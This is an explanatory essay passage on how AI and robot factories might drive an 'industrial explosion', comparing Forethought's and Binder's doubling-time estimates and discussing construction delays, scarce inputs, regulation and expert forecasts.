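Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how such growth might begin with AI directing human workers. The AI would watch them through cameras and other sensors, advise each one and reorganise whole factories. The paper estimates that AI direction could double the average worker's output, better organisation could triple output again, and moving people whose office work AI has taken over into manual jobs could double it once more. Together these multiply output by 12, which the paper rounds to about ten times today's physical output.

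This estimate looks high. The best companies often have better machines and products as well as better organisation, and the best workers may already work for them, so the first two factors probably overlap. Producing ten times as much would also take far more material, energy and equipment. In any case, the gain would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

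After that, robots gradually replace the workers. A network of factories, rather than an individual humanoid, would copy itself by making the parts, tools and machines for more factories. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long the first doubling of such a network would take, assuming today's machinery and plentiful AI to control it.

One estimate considers how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night at the pace of a very good worker might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, which will run for many years. Rapid growth would require constantly building new factories, which raises the estimate to one or two years. Excluding the cost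 of human office work lowers it to about a year or less.

The other estimate compares output with the value of buildings and machines. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about half of what theirs were worth, so copying them would take roughly two years of output. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less.

Growth would accelerate as robots became cheaper. In the economy as a whole, output has to double about three times before costs halve. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take six months each, and the following three would take three months each. After these nine doublings, output would have grown about 500-fold in a little over five years. The data for robots are poor, and Forethought accepts a range of one to five doublings before the growth rate doubles.

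### A yearly doubling from input-output tables

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates the growth of an automated economy in more detail. He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other industry. Aluminium makers, for example, buy electricity and ore, and aircraft makers buy aluminium. Companion tables record the buildings and machines each industry uses.

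Suppose an industry has equipment worth $100 and makes goods worth $150 a year. It spends $60 on materials and power, $10 on robots and chips to do the work, and $10 on replacing worn-out equipment. That leaves $70 for new equipment. If the industry continuously reinvests this money, it grows at a rate of 70% a year and doubles in about a year.

Real industries depend on one another, so Binder does the calculation for 402 of them at once. He uses a method by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of products that makes the whole system grow fastest. With American production methods from 2017, output doubles about once a year. Tables for other rich countries give similar results, and even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips makes little difference.

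The estimate makes the demanding assumptions that AI can do all the intellectual work people do, at a competitive price, and can control machines well enough to do physical work. Binder says today's systems are not close to meeting the first requirement. His main result is the fastest possible growth, so the economy in the calculation makes mostly machines, materials and energy. If it reinvested only half its output and used the rest for people, it would double every 20 months.

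Some assumptions make the result too low. The tables describe factories designed for human workers, and the calculation excludes new technology. Binder expects growth to be considerably faster in an economy that could change its methods.

He estimates that today's economy would take several years to double its total production, because it has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Electricity supply would double in about four years and again in another two. The yearly doubling therefore applies to a mature robot economy, not to the first few years after suitable AI appears.

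Forethought and Binder arrive at about the same doubling time, but this is not strong confirmation because Forethought's comparison of output with equipment uses the same kind of official American data as Binder's tables. If those data misrepresent an automated economy, both estimates would be affected.

Even if the estimate is right and a robot economy could double every year, the effect on AI would at first be smaller than the word "explosion" suggests. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI's researchers that the world's AI computing capacity is already growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. This is faster than a yearly doubling because chip designs improve and companies move money from other uses into chips. That shift can't continue forever, since the rest of the economy has a limited amount of money and power. A robot economy that doubled every year could therefore keep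 computing growing at its current rate when it would otherwise have slowed, but would speed it up only if the economy favoured chips or the robots improved.

### Delays, scarce inputs and regulation

Long construction times slow this kind of growth, because each new factory comes from the output of a smaller, earlier economy. If g is the growth rate and L is the delay in years between paying for equipment and using it, then:

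g × e^(g × L) = growth rate without a delay

The next table applies this to the invented industry that grows at 70% a year without any delay.

| Delay | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 years |
| 1 year | 1.5 years |
| 3 years | 2.4 years |
| 5 years | 3.1 years |

Binder's calculation with construction delays gives a doubling time of well under two years, similar to the result here for a delay of one year. However, TSMC says a new fab takes three to five years to build and bring to full production. If robots could not shorten that, chip output would double only every two and a half to three years, even if everything else in the economy doubled faster. Construction and ramp-up times may therefore matter more for the chip production loop than the average across 402 industries.

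The tables may also represent advanced chips badly, because much of the AI chip supply chain lies outside the United States and today's most advanced fabs use machines that hardly existed in 2017. Binder finds that a tenfold increase in chip costs hardly matters, but a shortage of precise optical parts can delay a fab however much anyone is willing to pay.

Raw materials are a weaker objection. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would do little to slow growth. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. An economy that used solar panels, batteries and nuclear power instead of fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

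Some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because everyone else could move to the remaining tasks. This argument works for tasks most people can learn quickly, but it is much less convincing for a task like aligning the mirrors of a lithography machine, which few people in the world know how to do.

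Epoch AI makes a related criticism of forecasts in which highly capable AI produces futuristic technology within a few years. It considers it quite plausible that automated research would quickly produce AI far better than human experts, but it questions the forecasts' assumption that a shortage of skilled workers is the main thing holding technology back.

Regulation and public opposition could delay all of this. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. According to Forethought, Binder's yearly doubling holds even under heavy regulation. A rule that raises costs might leave the long-run growth rate almost unchanged, but a ban or a slow permit keeps a factory out of the loop. Binder expects regulation to slow deployment but doubts that it could prevent it, because any country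 that allowed robot factories would become much richer than its rivals.

### Forecasts

Forecasters have mostly given probabilities for AI progress as a whole, not for the hardware loops. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. Effective compute includes both chips and software, so rapid improvement in either could cause that speedup. The forecasts predate METR's finding in October 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

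In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. Clark has seen more internal evidence than most forecasters, but also works for a company whose value depends on such progress. Even if the forecast comes true, the successor could be a better model trained on chips that people designed and made.

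Denain and Rivière's forecast of humanoid production in 2030 is more specific, but it is about an expansion run by people. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's 65% and 80% estimates are about AI-run chip research and production, but they have no date and apply only after complete automation. For example, someone who thought there was a 40% chance of completely automated chip research by 2035 and accepted the 65% estimate would put the chance of an accelerating chip technology loop by then at 26%, before allowing for regulation.
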